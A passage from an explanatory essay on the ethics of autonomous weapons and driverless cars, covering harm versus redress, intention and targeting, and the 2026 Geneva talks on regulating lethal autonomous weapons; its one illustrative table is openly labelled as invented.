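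Eggert also doesn't think that machines should simply follow the rules that apply to people. You may refuse to die for five strangers, but a government has to value all its citizens' lives equally, so it might have to forbid your car to favour you. A terrified soldier who shoots a civilian may have an excuse, but a robot can't have one, so she concludes that its rules should be stricter. Cars would also need different rules from weapons, because a car should minimise harm overall and a weapon should attack only people who have made themselves liable to attack.

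### Less harm or better redress

Even if nobody is to blame for a death, someone can still owe compensation, perhaps because they benefited from the machine. But Eggert thinks there is value in wrongdoers putting right what they did, and machines may make this rarer. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign, and in every case a court would punish someone and make them answer to the family. If machines fought instead, they would wrongly kill 60, and the families would get only money.

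Eggert says it would seem "fetishistic" to prefer the greater harm just to have better redress for it. Redress matters because people's rights matter, and the 40 extra victims had rights too. She still counts the loss of redress as a possible reason against the machines, and thinks its weight may vary from case to case. It might decide the matter if the machines would kill 99. The example makes the case for soldiers look stronger than it is, because few wars offer such complete redress. The conflict between reducing harm and preserving redress hardly arises for speeding fines, because an authority can refund them.

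The possibility of less harm is also the best argument against a ban. Despite their objection, Skerker and colleagues think machines might make far fewer mistakes of fact and execution, because battles increasingly move too fast for people to take in information. The figures in the table are invented.

| Cause of wrongful attack | Soldiers, per 1,000 attacks | Machine, per 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
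| Misreading the facts | 60 | 20 |
| Reacting too slowly or missing | 30 | 5 |
| Weighing the facts wrongly | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 55 |

This machine makes three times as many moral mistakes as the soldiers but carries out 45 fewer wrongful attacks. Someone who wants to ban it has to argue either that the 45 victims matter less than having a human decide, or that such a machine is unlikely to be built.

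The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* makes the second kind of argument. It observes that people who promote new weapons often promise more precision and humanity, yet today's most technologically sophisticated wars have devastated civilians on a wide scale. That is good evidence against trusting the promise, though it can't show what a future weapon would do. Article 36 similarly complains that people defend these weapons by pointing to an unspecified future technical solution.

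The table also leaves out what happens when other people get hold of the weapon. The ICRC expects armed groups and criminals to acquire autonomous weapons. Whoever has such a weapon can use it to attack people, whereas a thief can't fine anyone with a stolen speed camera. This is a strong reason for states to act before these weapons are common, as they did when they banned blinding lasers.

### Cars that kill without aiming

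A driverless car adjusts its speed and steering many times a minute, and any adjustment could kill someone. No one expects a person to approve each one. The natural explanation is that the user of a weapon wants to hit the target, whereas the owner of a car wants to get to work.

A carmaker knows, as a commander using an autonomous weapon does, that people will die. If it sells a million driverless cars, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone in a given year, it can expect about ten deaths a year. The difference is that the carmaker would be delighted if there were none, while a commander whose weapon hit nothing would have failed.

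Intending the harm seems to change what people demand. Suppose the police reprogrammed driverless cars to run down fleeing suspects whose faces matched a list. The cars would have the same sensors and just as little time to react, but most people would insist that a human decide, or that the police stop doing it.

It can't be the whole explanation, though. Lawmakers intend a speeding fine to make the driver worse off, and most people accept fines being issued with very little human judgment. Conversely, an air force that bombs a weapons factory may not want to kill the civilians next door, but someone still has to judge beforehand whether their deaths would be out of proportion to the military gain.

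A better explanation may be that targeting someone for harm requires a reason that applies to that person. Radar can supply one for a fine by showing that the driver was speeding. A sensor usually can't supply one for killing a man, because it can't reliably detect whether he is a combatant or is trying to surrender. A driverless car exposes every pedestrian to a small risk without targeting any of them, so no such reason is needed. The risk has to be low and fairly shared, which regulators can judge from crash records before they allow the car on the road. Requiring a passenger to approve each manoeuvre would only make the car more dangerous.

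Sharing the risk fairly is the harder requirement. Eggert notes that driverless cars would save people whom drunk or tired drivers would have killed, but would also kill some who would otherwise have been unharmed. Total deaths may fall while a particular cyclist's risk rises, and she could then make the same complaint as people who live near a faulty radar.

Intention causes a further problem, because a machine may not have any. Many people think you may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but may not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Arguably, the push is wrong partly because you would be using him as a means. If a robot can't use anyone as a means, perhaps it may push him, and we could make a wrong act permissible by delegating it. To avoid this, Eggert suggests basing a machine's rules, such as "never kill civilians", on the rights of possible victims rather than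 on the state of mind of whoever acts. One could also reply that whoever programmed the robot to push people off bridges intended to use them.

### The Geneva talks and their outcome

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under a 1980 convention that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

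A group of government experts finished three years of work on lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, provisionally described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the final text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. A weapon intended for supervised use would therefore count if it could also attack unsupervised.

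The experts also agreed that these weapons require human judgment and control, but states interpret this differently. Turkey declared it didn't read the text as requiring constant direct control, and opposed using it as the basis for a binding treaty. At a preparatory meeting a few days later, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said each state should choose its own form of control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and thought the weapons had big advantages for complying with the law of war. Austria complained that a few delegations had pushed through fundamental changes at the last minute.

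The ICRC doesn't ask for a person to approve every attack either. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. These restrictions are rule-setting decisions, like setting a speed limit and choosing where to put the camera. Within them, a machine could still choose which tank to destroy, killing the crew inside.

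In August the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president renewed their joint call for binding rules "with even greater urgency", as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating such rules. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

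The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that over the next two years the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the outcome, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Under the existing law of war, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon must still spare civilians and soldiers who surrender, but no dedicated treaty requires anyone to look at the target before the weapon strikes.
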